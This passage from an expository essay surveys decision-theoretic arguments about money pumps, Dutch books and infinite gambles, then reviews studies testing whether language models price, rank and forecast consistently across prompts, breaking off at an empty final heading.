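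For finite lists, this is essentially the principle that Savage used in his theory of expected utility. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, quotes Savage's example of a businessman who would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and also if he knew the Democrats would. He should therefore buy it without waiting for the result.

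One could keep Savage's principle and reject the countable version. Russell and Isaacs reply that the main arguments for the two are nearly identical. People who break either principle will sometimes pay to avoid information, and they will also reject good advice. Suppose a friend with Lin's tastes learns what A will pay and may tell Lin only whether to exchange it. Lin can predict that the friend will recommend the exchange, but she won't want to follow the advice. Questions with infinitely many possible answers are also not unusual.

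Russell and Isaacs also answer the argument from Satan's apple. Eve may be excused for choosing an option that is worse than another, because every option she has is worse than some other. But Lin could have kept A and paid nothing, and no other option was certain to turn out better. The other defence, that Lin only lacks the ability to bind herself, is equally available to people who break Savage's finite principle, and it resembles Hedden's comparison of a money-pumped agent to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Anyone who uses it to excuse Lin should also accept it for finite money pumps in general.

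This seems right, and it leaves money-pump theorists with a difficult choice. They can say that a payment like Lin's proves an agent is irrational, but then it is irrational to value each extra dollar, or each extra year of life, as much as the last. Otherwise, they need to explain why similar payments prove that other agents are irrational.

### Putting a limit on utility

The standard way to block both McGee's book and Lin's trades is to require bounded utilities. If no outcome has a utility above 1,000, the prizes in either gamble cannot keep doubling in value. Lin's ticket then has a finite expected utility, and she would refuse to exchange it if she learned that it would pay enough.

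McGee himself thought it unreasonable to require bounded utilities. Russell and Isaacs quote his objection that, with bounded utilities, there must be some future time so distant that we should trade a thousand years of complete happiness, beginning then, for a Snickers bar today. He could not believe that rationality requires us to care so little about our long-term welfare. Arntzenius and his colleagues imagine a Methuselah who would prefer any nonzero chance of a longer life, however small, to a certain dollar, provided the extension was long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but no bounded utility function fits them.

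Arntzenius and colleagues also doubt that unbounded utilities are the source of the problem, because one can divide the bets among many people. Bet 3 in the simplified book above, for example, gives equal chances of losing 7 dollars and winning 8. Seven people could each risk 1 dollar to win 8/7 dollars. If we divide every bet like this, nobody risks more than a dollar or wins more than two, so the bets can be favourable even to people with bounded utilities. The group still loses a dollar for certain. Infinitely many favourable bets can therefore add up to a sure loss without unbounded utilities. But a loss shared among infinitely many people is no more evidence of irrationality than the loss shared by Ann and Ben, and a single person with bounded utilities is still safe from McGee's book.

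Russell gives another reason for calling the demand for bounded utilities an overreaction. The countable principle rules out utilities that are finite but unbounded, but it allows some outcomes to be *infinitely* better than others. In an example from his paper with Isaacs, Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She ranks gambles by their chance of the aquarium and uses the chance of the park only to break ties. She therefore prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the park for certain, even if she would otherwise stay at home. No real-valued utility function represents these preferences, but nobody can build a St. Petersburg gamble from them.

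The principle forbids an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before, measured from some fixed starting point. Russell proves that preferences satisfy the principle exactly when a list of bounded utilities can represent them, with each utility on the list taking absolute priority over those after it. Such a list can represent more preferences than a single bounded utility can, but not Methuselah's if each extension of his life is only finitely better than a dollar. Russell and Isaacs find his preferences reasonable and the countable principle well supported, and say they don't know which to give up.

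### Gambles with the same chances

Lin was indifferent between tickets A and B because they offered the same chances of the same prizes. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show that an agent whose valuations satisfy a weak requirement of coherence cannot always be indifferent in such cases when the gambles are St. Petersburg gambles. This conflicts with the seemingly obvious principle that someone who cares only about money should always be indifferent between gambles with the same chances of the same prizes.

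Let Z be the original gamble, which pays 2^n dollars if the first heads comes on toss n. Now toss a second fair coin once, and define two more gambles on both coins:

| Gamble | Second coin lands heads | Second coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Z | 2^n | 2^n |
| X₁ | 2^(n+1) | 2 |
| X₂ | 2 | 2^(n+1) |

All three gambles have the same chance of each payoff. X₁, for example, has a 1/2 chance of paying 2 dollars (if the second coin lands tails), a 1/4 chance of paying 4 dollars (if the second coin lands heads and n is 1), and so on.

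But X₁ and X₂ together always pay 2^(n+1) + 2 dollars, which is 2 dollars more than two Z tickets pay. If n is 3, for instance, one of the X gambles pays 16 dollars and the other pays 2, while the two Z tickets pay 8 each. If the agent is indifferent between Z and each of the X gambles, swapping a Z ticket for either one is worth nothing to it. By the package principle, making both swaps should then also be worth nothing, although together they are certain to gain 2 dollars. So the agent must prefer at least one of the X gambles to Z.

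An agent that values gambles by their chances alone is open to a finite Dutch book. Suppose it has X₁ and X₂, and a trader offers it a Z ticket and one cent for X₁, then another Z ticket and another cent for X₂. Each exchange looks like a gain of one cent, but after both the agent is $1.98 worse off however the coins land. As with other Dutch books, it could avoid the loss by considering the two exchanges together.

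Seidenfeld and his colleagues follow de Finetti in calling an agent's valuations coherent if no finite set of bets at the corresponding prices is certain to lose more than some fixed amount. This requirement is weak for unbounded gambles, even when their expected values are finite. For example, a ticket that pays n dollars if a fair coin first lands heads on toss n has an expected value of 2 dollars. An agent can price it at 3 dollars and still be coherent, because no finite combination of the ticket with bounded bets guarantees a loss. They show that an agent with such a price must also assign a different value to some other gamble with the same chances of the same payoffs.

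The coherent agent avoids the loss from the trader's two exchanges, but it can lose money in another way. The premiums it puts on X₁ and X₂ over Z add up to 2 dollars, so at least one of them is a dollar or more. Suppose it is the premium on X₁. The agent will then pay 90 cents to exchange Z for X₁. The trader can toss a new coin and build two new gambles from X₁ the same way X₁ and X₂ were built from Z. The agent will pay another 90 cents to exchange X₁ for one of these. After a hundred such exchanges, it has paid 90 dollars for a gamble with the same chance of each payoff as the one it began with.

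This differs from a usual money pump because the final gamble may pay more than Z would have. Each exchange doubles the prize if the new coin falls one way and reduces it to 2 dollars if it falls the other way. But after the hundred exchanges, the agent has the same chance of winning each prize as before and is 90 dollars poorer.

The agent's utility for money and its ranking of any two particular gambles have stayed the same throughout, so its valuations don't depend on context. But they violate the principle that the chances and utilities of a gamble's outcomes determine the gamble's value. That principle also fails in Gaifman and Liu's system, for different reasons.

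### Values that exist only in comparisons

Some philosophers respond to infinite gambles by no longer giving each one a value of its own. In "Relative Expectation Theory" (2008), Mark Colyvan compares two options state by state. The advantage of A over B is

p(s₁) × [u(A, s₁) − u(B, s₁)] + p(s₂) × [u(A, s₂) − u(B, s₂)] + …,

where u(A, s) is the utility of what A produces in state s. Suppose one ticket pays the St. Petersburg prize and another pays the same prize plus a dollar, on the same coin. Both have infinite expected values, so the usual method cannot rank them. Colyvan's method can, because the second ticket pays a dollar more in every state and so has an advantage of exactly 1.

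A gamble then has a separate value for each alternative it is compared with. Although this resembles context-dependent valuation, the comparisons are consistent as long as the sums converge. If A has an advantage of 3 over B, and B has an advantage of 2 over C, then A has an advantage of 5 over C. The advantages cannot form a cycle, and adding a third option does not change how the first two compare, so a trader cannot build a money pump from finitely many trades.

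The method gives no answer for Lin's tickets, because the states in which A pays more and those in which B pays more both contribute infinite amounts to the sum. Once she learns that A will pay 16 dollars, though, the advantage of B is infinite, and she will still pay 100 dollars for the exchange. Before she learns it, the method does not rank "A less 50 dollars" against "B less 100 dollars", so it neither requires nor forbids paying the trader to keep quiet. If she does pay, she loses 50 dollars for nothing.

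Other comparisons depend on how we group the states. When we compare X₁ and Z, each state in which the second coin lands heads contributes 1/2, and the state in which it lands tails and the first coin takes n tosses contributes 1/2^n − 1/2. If we pair the two states for each n, the pairs add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. If we instead pair each heads state with the tails state for the next n, the total is 1/2.

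An agent that used whichever grouping a problem presented would value exchanging Z for X₁ at 1 dollar in one problem and 50 cents in another, which is ordinary context-dependent valuation. A trader could sell the agent X₁ for Z and 90 cents under the first grouping, then buy X₁ back for Z and 60 cents under the second, leaving the agent with Z and 30 cents less. To avoid this loss, the agent must either always use the same grouping or make no comparison when the answer depends on the grouping.

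Paul Bartha's "Taking Stock of Infinite Value" (2007) develops *relative utilities*, which compare two options from the standpoint of a third. Russell and Isaacs compare outings in a similar way. Suppose Maggie's friend is indifferent between a guaranteed trip to the park and a gamble that gives a one-in-five chance of the aquarium and otherwise leaves her at home. Relative to home, the aquarium is five times as good for her as the park. Such ratios change with the starting point. On the earlier scale, with Amsterdam at 0, Dublin at 1/2, Bangkok at 3/4 and Cardiff at 1, Cardiff is 4/3 times as good as Bangkok relative to Amsterdam, but twice as good relative to Dublin. Because only the zero of the scale has moved, relative utilities of this kind don't give a trader a new opportunity. But they don't remove the one he already has with Lin, because any prize she learns about will still seem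 infinitely worse than a fresh ticket.

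## Whether language models value the same thing differently across prompts

The permit agent is invented, but researchers have put similar questions to real *language models*, which are programs that have learned from a very large body of text how to continue a piece of writing. People now ask these models for prices, forecasts and investment choices, and the answers sometimes depend on how they write the *prompt*, the text they give the model.

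A model is easier to test than a person in one way. If every question starts a new conversation, the model doesn't remember earlier questions and its parameters stay the same. A change of taste therefore can't explain why its answers differ, and new information can explain the difference only if the prompt contains it. Random variation could still explain it, because models usually choose their words partly by chance.

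The permit example left out the possibility that an agent has several stable sets of values and draws one at random for each answer. Such an agent might price the permit at 70 dollars half the time and at 50 the other half, whichever list it sees. Its average price would be 60 dollars in both contexts, so comparing the averages would reveal nothing unusual.

None of this requires a model to want anything. In these experiments, a model's values are whatever values would best account for its answers.

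### Two ways to ask for a price

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models to estimate what a person would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Each prompt described the person's preferences, so the models were estimating someone else's values, but their estimates for the same person should still be consistent with one another.

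An *item query* asks for the most the person would pay for one item. An *offer-pair query* names two items with their prices, and asks how much to add to the price of the second to make the person indifferent between them. If item x is worth U(x) dollars to her and costs p, buying it leaves her U(x) − p better off. For x at price p and y at price q, the answer to the offer-pair query should be

[U(y) − q] − [U(x) − p].

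Suppose a model answers that a traveler would pay up to 400 dollars for a morning flight and up to 500 for a direct one. The morning flight costs 300 dollars and the direct flight 360, so buying them would leave her 100 and 140 dollars better off, respectively. The direct flight could therefore cost 40 dollars more before she became indifferent between the two offers. If the model is asked for this amount and answers 10 dollars, the discrepancy is 30 dollars. Its answers to the item queries imply that the direct flight is worth 100 dollars more to her than the morning flight, but its answer to the offer-pair query implies a difference of only 70 dollars, which is the 10 dollars plus the 60-dollar difference in price.

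A trader could exploit an agent that acted on both answers. He buys the agent's morning ticket for 401 dollars and sells the agent a direct ticket for 499, so the agent has paid 98 dollars to change flights. He then offers the morning ticket and 71 dollars in exchange for the direct ticket. The agent accepts because, by its offer-pair answer, the trade gains it a dollar. It now has its original ticket back but has lost 27 dollars, which is the 30-dollar discrepancy between its answers minus the one dollar the trader gave it as an incentive in each of the three trades.

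Ford and colleagues asked each model 300 such questions, 15 times each, and averaged the answers. They then looked for the set of dollar values, one for each item, that came closest to all the averages, and tested whether the remaining mismatch was larger than chance would produce. They ran this test nine times for each model, using three descriptions of a person for each kind of item. Five models failed all nine tests, and Qwen 3.6 27B failed four. The typical mismatch, as a percentage of the average listed price, was:

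| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% |

The hotel questions had a different design, so these figures don't show that models are worse at pricing hotels. Qwen had the largest mismatch for hotels but failed the fewest tests, probably because its answers varied more from one call to the next, which makes chance harder to rule out. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence of consistency.

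The clearest disagreements were between the two kinds of query. Depending on the model, 42% to 88% of the 48 comparisons between them showed a difference unlikely to be due to chance. In one to six of the 48, the two kinds of query clearly favoured opposite offers, so a program's choice between the offers would depend on which kind it used.

These are differences between averages, so they show an effect of the question's form that repeated asking would not remove. Drawing at random from several sets of values would not explain them either, unless the chance of drawing each set depended on the kind of query, which is itself an effect of context. For example, if a model valued a room at 100 dollars half the time and 200 dollars the other half, its average answers to both kinds of query would match those of an agent that always valued the room at 150 dollars.

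It is less clear that the values themselves change. A model could have one settled value for each room and get the subtraction wrong. A trader could exploit such mistakes as easily as inconsistent values, but we would blame the model's arithmetic rather than its values. The test also assumes that each extra dollar matters as much to the person as the last, which may be false for someone on a tight budget.

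### One ranking with errors, or several rankings

Models also make cyclic choices, like the professor with three contracts. Researchers have usually treated these cycles as random errors around a single ranking. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this assumption on seven fairly small models that anyone can download.

Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If each option has a fixed score and the model's choices vary only because of independent random errors in the scores, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time, because the gap between the scores of A and C is at least as large as the gap between those of B and C. A lower figure is evidence against a single ranking, even if the model picks A over C more often than not. Chawla and colleagues measured how far the models'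 choices fell short of this standard and compared the result with what random errors would produce.

The researchers asked each model to compare every pair of items within four lists of 50, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. The models chose the funnier joke, the person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, the city with more people, and the isotope with the longer half-life. In nearly every case, their choices departed from a single ranking by more than random errors would explain. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. These inconsistencies remained when the researchers analyzed each wording and each order separately, so changes in wording or order do not explain them.

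An agent that switches between several consistent rankings can produce a cycle in its overall choices. Suppose an agent ranks three options in the order A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A a third of the time, and C, A, B a third of the time. It picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three, and C over A two times in three. Condorcet found the same pattern in elections, where majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A even though each voter has a consistent ranking.

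Chawla and colleagues fitted a model of this kind with up to five rankings. In most cases, it predicted choices on held-out pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. For the runaway car, the best description of DeepSeek-R1 14B used almost five rankings, while the best description of Gemma 4 31B used only one. The human answers, which came from many people, included a common ranking that favored sparing children and pregnant women and a less common one that favored sparing doctors and executives.

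The method finds several rankings even on factual questions, so finding several moral rankings may not mean that a model has several moral outlooks. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among 50 cities by population in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. This is confusion about a fact, and some of the moral rankings could be confusion too. A single ranking described Gemma 4 31B best in three of the four tasks, yet its choices still broke the rule for random errors, so something other than several rankings must be responsible. The errors may not be independent, or the value of an option may depend on what the model is comparing it with, as the value of staying at home does for Maurice.

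Mixing several rankings also cannot produce every pattern of choices. No ranking can put A above B, B above C and C above A, so each satisfies at most two of these conditions. For any mixture of rankings, the chances of picking A over B, B over C and C over A therefore add up to at most 2. Suppose an agent picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 60% of the time. It then picks C over A 40% of the time, and the three chances add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2. No mixture of rankings could produce these choices, even though the agent's majority choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

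In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found that language models often value the same thing differently across prompts. They asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, such as a betrayal of loyalty or the destruction of something sacred. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model's output rather than estimating it from samples. Each model made 12 sets of choices, covering six levels of severity in two presentation orders. Of the 60 sets, 36 fitted a single ranking when only the more likely answer to each question was counted. Only 8 fitted a ranking that the model followed at least 90% of the time, and 13 could have come from a mixture of rankings.

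Reversing the order in which the two violations appeared changed the ranking, or changed which comparisons contradicted it, in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the violation Grok had ranked worst became its second least serious. Reversing the descriptions doesn't change the outcomes, unlike making the violations more severe, which might reasonably change how a model ranks them. Sampling error can't explain the changes either, because the researchers had the probabilities themselves. This is strong evidence that context alone can change how a model ranks two outcomes.

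When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, the averages for four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings. Gemini's averages fitted a mixture although none of its separate sets did. Chawla and colleagues also combined wordings and orders when they fitted their rankings, so some of the rankings they found may come from that combination. The two results don't strictly conflict, because several rankings can predict choices better than one without describing them exactly. The two studies also tested different models, and Wasson and colleagues looked at answers the models gave without reasoning first.

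### Consistent choices that do not carry over

Other tests make models look much more consistent. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving some number of lives in one country or another, or funding one policy or another. They fitted a ranking to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. The predictions were right 94.4% of the time on average, and at least 88.9% of the time for every combination of model and outcome type.

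This is compatible with the cycles in the other experiments. With 50 outcomes there are 1,225 pairs, so a ranking that predicted 94.4% of the choices would get about 69 wrong, and those errors could form a regular pattern. The accuracy figure also measures only which outcome a model picked, not how reliably it picked it. More importantly, the choices used to test the ranking took the same form as those used to build it. The permit agent would pass this kind of test perfectly if we showed it only one price list.

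Zhou and Ackerman then changed the decision problem. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. Half of the prompts used outcomes from the top third of the model's own ranking, and the rest used outcomes from the bottom third. Other language models then compared work from the two halves without knowing which outcome was at stake.

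The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from an even split, and none of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Offering a preferred outcome also didn't improve the work compared with offering no outcome. A prompt urging the models to make an effort produced the better work 76.8% of the time, with a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations, so the models were capable of doing better. When the sponsor would fund something harmful, the work got worse, winning only 40.5% of comparisons with work done with no outcome at stake.

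So we can't assume that an outcome that matters in one decision problem will matter in another. But this doesn't quite show that the model values one outcome in two different ways, because the quality of an essay doesn't measure how much the model values the reward for writing it. A model may prefer one reward to another and still write equally well for either, just as a clerk may prefer one charity to another without typing any faster for it. A trader couldn't profit from this difference between preference and effort unless the model also ignored its preferences when it traded.

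Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, ran a test closer to the permit agent's price lists. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described by its expected return and risk, and allowed only a one-word answer. The models almost always ranked the investments consistently and avoided any that had both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. Ranking investments may be easier than ranking moral violations, because a model can do it with a simple rule about two numbers.

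The models did much worse on *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which requires that the relative chances of choosing two options stay the same when a worse option is added. Suppose a model picks an investment with a return of 8% and a risk of 10% three times as often as one with a return of 12% and a risk of 20%. We then add a third investment with a return of 5% and a risk of 25%, which is worse than both. If the model now picks the first investment only one and a half times as often as the second, the odds have halved. Buchanan and Foster's index, which is 1 when the odds stay the same, would fall to 2/3.

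They conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not. This conclusion assumes that the scale connecting values to odds stays fixed. If a longer menu only makes a model's choices more random, the odds will move closer to even although the model's values haven't changed. Similarly, utilities of 0, 10 and 20 describe the same preferences as 0, 1 and 2. But the models also valued the same option differently depending on its place in the menu, which is harder to explain as extra randomness. Buchanan and Foster expect such effects to show up in a model's choices only when it is close to indifferent.

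### A vote in two wordings

Wang and Zhang (2026) found the largest change in choice. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, they gave 82 models two versions of a vote between options A and B, and asked each model 20 times per version. In one, which we can call the individual wording, every living human must choose. You survive if you choose A, and you die if you choose B and less than 50% of people choose B. In the other, the collective wording, those who chose B die if more than 50% choose A, and everyone survives if more than 50% choose B. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with the individual wording and 68.8% with the collective wording.

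For most model families, repeated trials show that the shift is not noise. Mistral's models never chose B under the individual wording and always chose it under the collective one. The rate for DeepSeek's models rose only from 25% to 35%. But unless the two wordings describe the same outcomes, the shift doesn't show that models value one outcome in two ways.

Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent, which is nearly right. If exactly half of the people choose B, you live under the individual wording, but the collective wording doesn't cover this case. A tie among billions of people is too unlikely to matter much. A more important difference is that the individual wording mentions only your own survival, so you have to infer that the same rule applies to everyone else. Taken literally, it puts no one else's life at stake, so it gives a model no reason to choose B.

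Even if the outcomes are identical, the best choice depends on what other people will do. Someone who chooses A survives in every case, so the only reason to choose B is to help form the majority that saves everyone who chose B. A person who cares about others could reasonably choose B if she expected the vote to be close or B to win, but if she expected almost everyone to choose A, she would probably die without saving anyone. She might also expect the other voters to have read the same text, which would make its wording evidence about how they will vote.

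These expectations would be correct if all the voters were models reading the same wording. Under the individual wording, B would lose heavily and those who chose it would die, while under the collective wording, B would win and everybody would live. A model could therefore value every outcome the same under both wordings and differ only in its credence about how the others will vote. In the classic experiment on the disease that threatens 600 people, by contrast, the results don't depend on anyone else's choice.

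The models may also have responded to the promise of survival in the individual wording without considering other voters. One could separate these explanations by stating everyone's fate in both wordings and telling the models what share of the other voters had already chosen B. If the large shift remained, it would be much better evidence of a pure framing effect.

A similar problem affects comparisons between a model's general principles and its particular choices. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked models whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, then gave them cases in which a car could swerve and kill one person or two. They found large average shifts, but killing two people is a different outcome from killing one, so someone can accept sacrificing one person and reject sacrificing two without contradicting herself.

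### Forecasts as betting prices

An agent can also have fixed values but inconsistent credences, like the agent with credences of 0.3 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested 15 models for this inconsistency by treating their forecasts as betting prices and calculating how much a bettor could be sure of winning.

The researchers showed a model a stock's last 60 daily returns, measured in units of their usual variation, and asked about the next day's return, z. They divided the possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1. Taking one, two or three of these ranges together gives 14 events, such as "z is below −1" or "z is between −1 and 1". They asked about each event in a separate conversation.

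Let pᵢ be the probability the model gives to event i, and let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The bettor stakes bᵢ on event i, with a negative stake meaning that he sells the bet. He chooses the stakes so that his gain in the worst outcome is as large as possible:

guaranteed profit = max over b of min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), where Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

The limit on the total stake stops the bettor from increasing his profit simply by betting more. Finding his largest guaranteed profit is a *linear program*, a kind of problem that computers can solve exactly, because the profit in each outcome and the limits on the stakes can be written as linear expressions. That profit is zero if the forecasts obey the laws of probability and above zero if they don't.

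In one of their examples, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 that z would be between −1 and 0, and 0.3833 that it would be between 0 and 1. The two add up to 0.7833, but the model gave 0.8167 to the event that z would be between −1 and 1. The bettor buys a third of a unit of each of the narrow bets and sells a third of a unit of the wide one:

- He pays (0.4000 + 0.3833)/3 = 0.2611 for the narrow bets.
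- He receives 0.8167/3 = 0.2722 for the wide bet.
- If z is between −1 and 1, he wins a third on one narrow bet and pays out a third on the wide one. Otherwise, nobody wins anything.

He therefore gains 0.0111 per unit staked, whatever the stock does.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that this number is also the distance between the model's forecasts and the nearest consistent ones, measured by the largest change in any single forecast. Raising each narrow probability by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount makes them agree, and no smaller adjustment would. For the rain agent, the number is 0.05, because the bettor can buy half a unit of each bet for 0.45 and collect 0.5. The nearest consistent credences are 0.35 and 0.65.

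The average guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, a factor of nearly 100. The models' accuracy differed much less, although the more consistent models tended to be more accurate. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five repetitions 95% of the time, and averaging its answers reduced the profit only slightly, so random variation explains little of its inconsistency. The researchers asked the other models each question only once, so chance could have affected those results more.

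One experiment tested the effect of irrelevant context on GPT-OSS-120B by adding a short note to the prompt. In one note, the person asking mentions having had coffee that morning, and in another, that their phone battery is at 70%. Most of the notes increased the guaranteed profit, sometimes tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one in which the person admits to knowing little about forecasting but has a gut feeling of about 70%.

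Such a note might do this by, for example, pulling every answer halfway towards 70%. A model that would otherwise have given an event a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.2 would then give them 0.75 and 0.45, which add up to 1.2. The experiment differs slightly from the permit example because the bettor trades only on forecasts that the model made with the same note in the prompt. It therefore shows that the note makes the model less consistent within one context. A bettor who could also trade between prompts with and without the note might win more.

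Useful information could also increase the profit. Adding the company's name increased it, and adding a news headline increased it further. A headline may be a good reason to change every forecast, but the new forecasts should still be consistent with each other. By contrast, asking about all 14 events in one prompt almost eliminated the inconsistency.

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found a similar difference with questions about politics, technology and entertainment. They tested three models on 30 sets of related questions. Some sets described the same event in two ways, the kind of case Skyrms had in mind when he wrote of evaluating bets consistently however one describes them. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the sets allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and type of inconsistency. When they asked the questions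 in the same conversation, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one set in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

These counts probably include some noise, because two answers can differ by chance and even a small difference allows a Dutch book. But the contrast suggests that models can often apply the laws of probability when they can see their earlier answers. This doesn't show that their credences were consistent beforehand, because a model that answers 0.6 for rain can then subtract from 1 to get 0.4 for no rain, even if it would have answered 0.6 for no rain in a new conversation.

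### From stated prices to actual losses

None of these experiments made a model lose money through a sequence of trades. Andrews and Sarkar point out that nobody could trade on the forecasts they collected, so their "profits" only measure inconsistency. Ford and colleagues asked models for prices but never charged those prices. Buchanan and Foster warn that someone could use a model's cyclic preferences to take wealth from the person it acts for, but the models in their experiment had almost none.

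A model would lose as the permit agent did only if it traded at the prices it states, and it might not. The models in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment also stated clear preferences that had no effect on their work. A model might also notice partway through a series of trades that it was about to sell something for less than it had just paid.

An experiment could test this by giving a model some money and a few goods, then offering trades whose form changes from one offer to the next. A second group of trials, with every offer in the same form, would show how much a model loses through random variation alone. Telling the model about all the offers in advance would test whether foresight protects it from losses.

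It would also matter whether the offers came in one conversation or several. A company might run many copies of a model that share one budget but don't have access to each other's conversations. A trader could then sell to one copy and buy from another. This would be like trading with Ann and Ben when they share a bank account, except that the copies would differ only in their prompts.

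## Where learned inconsistency comes from and whether training or exploitation removes it

Language models first learn by predicting text written by people who disagree with each other. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, argues that this disagreement is enough to make a model of any size price the same claim differently in different styles of writing. The paper is a single-author preprint with no outside review, but its central argument is short enough to check by hand.

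### Two authors and one claim

Suppose two authors disagree about whether a town's bridge is older than its church. The first always writes that it is, and the second always writes that it isn't. Each writes 100 texts. The first writes 70 in a formal style and 30 in a casual one, and the second does the reverse. So the claim that the bridge is older appears in 70 of the 100 formal texts but only 30 of the 100 casual ones.

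Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever the author actually wrote next. The usual penalty is −ln q, where q is that probability. If a model gives "the bridge is older" a probability of q after a formal opening, its average penalty on the formal texts is

−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The average penalty is lowest when q is 0.7. After a casual opening, the best value is 0.3. A model that gave 0.5 in both styles would have an average penalty of 0.693 instead of 0.611, so training pushes it away from the consistent answer. Training on more text or using a larger model would only bring the answers closer to 0.7 and 0.3.

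The model is consistent within each style, because it gives the opposite claim a probability of 0.3 in the formal style and 0.7 in the casual one. But if it bets according to its probabilities, a trader can sell it a one-dollar bet on the claim for 70 cents in the formal style and buy the bet back for 30 cents in the casual style. The trader gains 40 cents whichever building is older, just as the other trader gained from the permit.

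In Dragonevskiy's general version, a share (1 + ρ)/2 of each author's texts is in that author's usual style. The two prices are then (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, which differ by ρ, here 0.4. Dragonevskiy gives ρ as the guaranteed profit but also limits the bettor's total stake to one unit, and buying one unit while selling another uses two. With half a unit on each side, the bettor gains only ρ/2, or 0.2. Each price would have to move by the same amount to reach 0.5, which fits the rule that the profit equals the distance to the nearest consistent forecasts. The error doesn't affect the argument, since a bettor can multiply his profit by multiplying his stakes, as Filbry and colleagues point out. Dragonevskiy's training penalty uses the halved figure.

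One defence of the model is that it predicted the text correctly. A formal opening is evidence that the first author is writing, and a reader who knew both authors would make the same predictions. Dragonevskiy accepts this but replies that people who question the finished model choose their own wording, which is no evidence about the age of a bridge. The model should then obey the *law of one price*, which requires a claim to have the same price however someone asks about it. The fault lies in the mismatch between what the model was trained to do and how it is now used.

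The reply seems right and could go further. Even in the original texts, style is evidence about what the author will write, but it is evidence about the bridge only if one author is better informed than the other. Nicholas Asher and Swarnadeep Bhar's *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) shows how much the probability that a sentence is written can differ from the probability that it is true. In their example, a language has only four sentences: p, not-p, q, and "p or not-p". A model gives p and q a probability of 1/4 each and not-p a probability of 0. This leaves 1/2 for "p or not-p", which cannot be false. That is a sensible estimate of how often people write the sentence, but anyone who bought a bet on its truth at that price would be certain to double their money.

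Dragonevskiy applies the law of one price only to wordings that the model's deployers have declared equivalent, and they may be wrong. A question about football means one thing in British English and another in American English, so a model that answers the two differently may have understood both. Someone still has to decide which questions are the same, just as Broome had to decide which outcomes are the same.

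### Whether real models fit the explanation

Dragonevskiy tested four small models, of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on questions such as which of two mountains is higher. Within a single question format, their answers were nearly consistent. The median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024 per unit staked, too little to justify continuing the project by a standard set in advance.

Profits were larger than the medians for some pairs of formats. A bettor could gain an average of 0.15 per unit from the smallest model and 0.06 from the largest by betting on the same claim in a Russian yes-or-no question and an English true-or-false question. The largest model was consistent about capital cities and people's ages, but the median profit from it was 0.43 for the heights of mountains and 0.48 for the lengths of rivers. The maximum profit from such a pair of bets is 0.5, when the model is certain that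 a claim is true under one description and certain that it is false under another.

These results fit the story of the two authors, but Dragonevskiy noticed the pattern only after collecting the data and does not count it as a test. Alternatively, the models may have learned less in one language than in the other. To test the story directly, researchers could train small models on texts by invented authors, vary how reliably style reveals the author, and check whether the gap between the prices changes with it.

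Text prediction may also not be the main source of inconsistency. *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom* (2025) examined ten versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 models. Their choices mostly satisfied transitivity, and only the versions that Meta had trained further to chat and follow instructions violated it. Dragonevskiy found something similar when training a model only to answer factual questions correctly. The average profit from bets on chains such as "A is taller than B, B is taller than C" rose from 0.004 to 0.020, although the training included no such chains.

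### From claims to values

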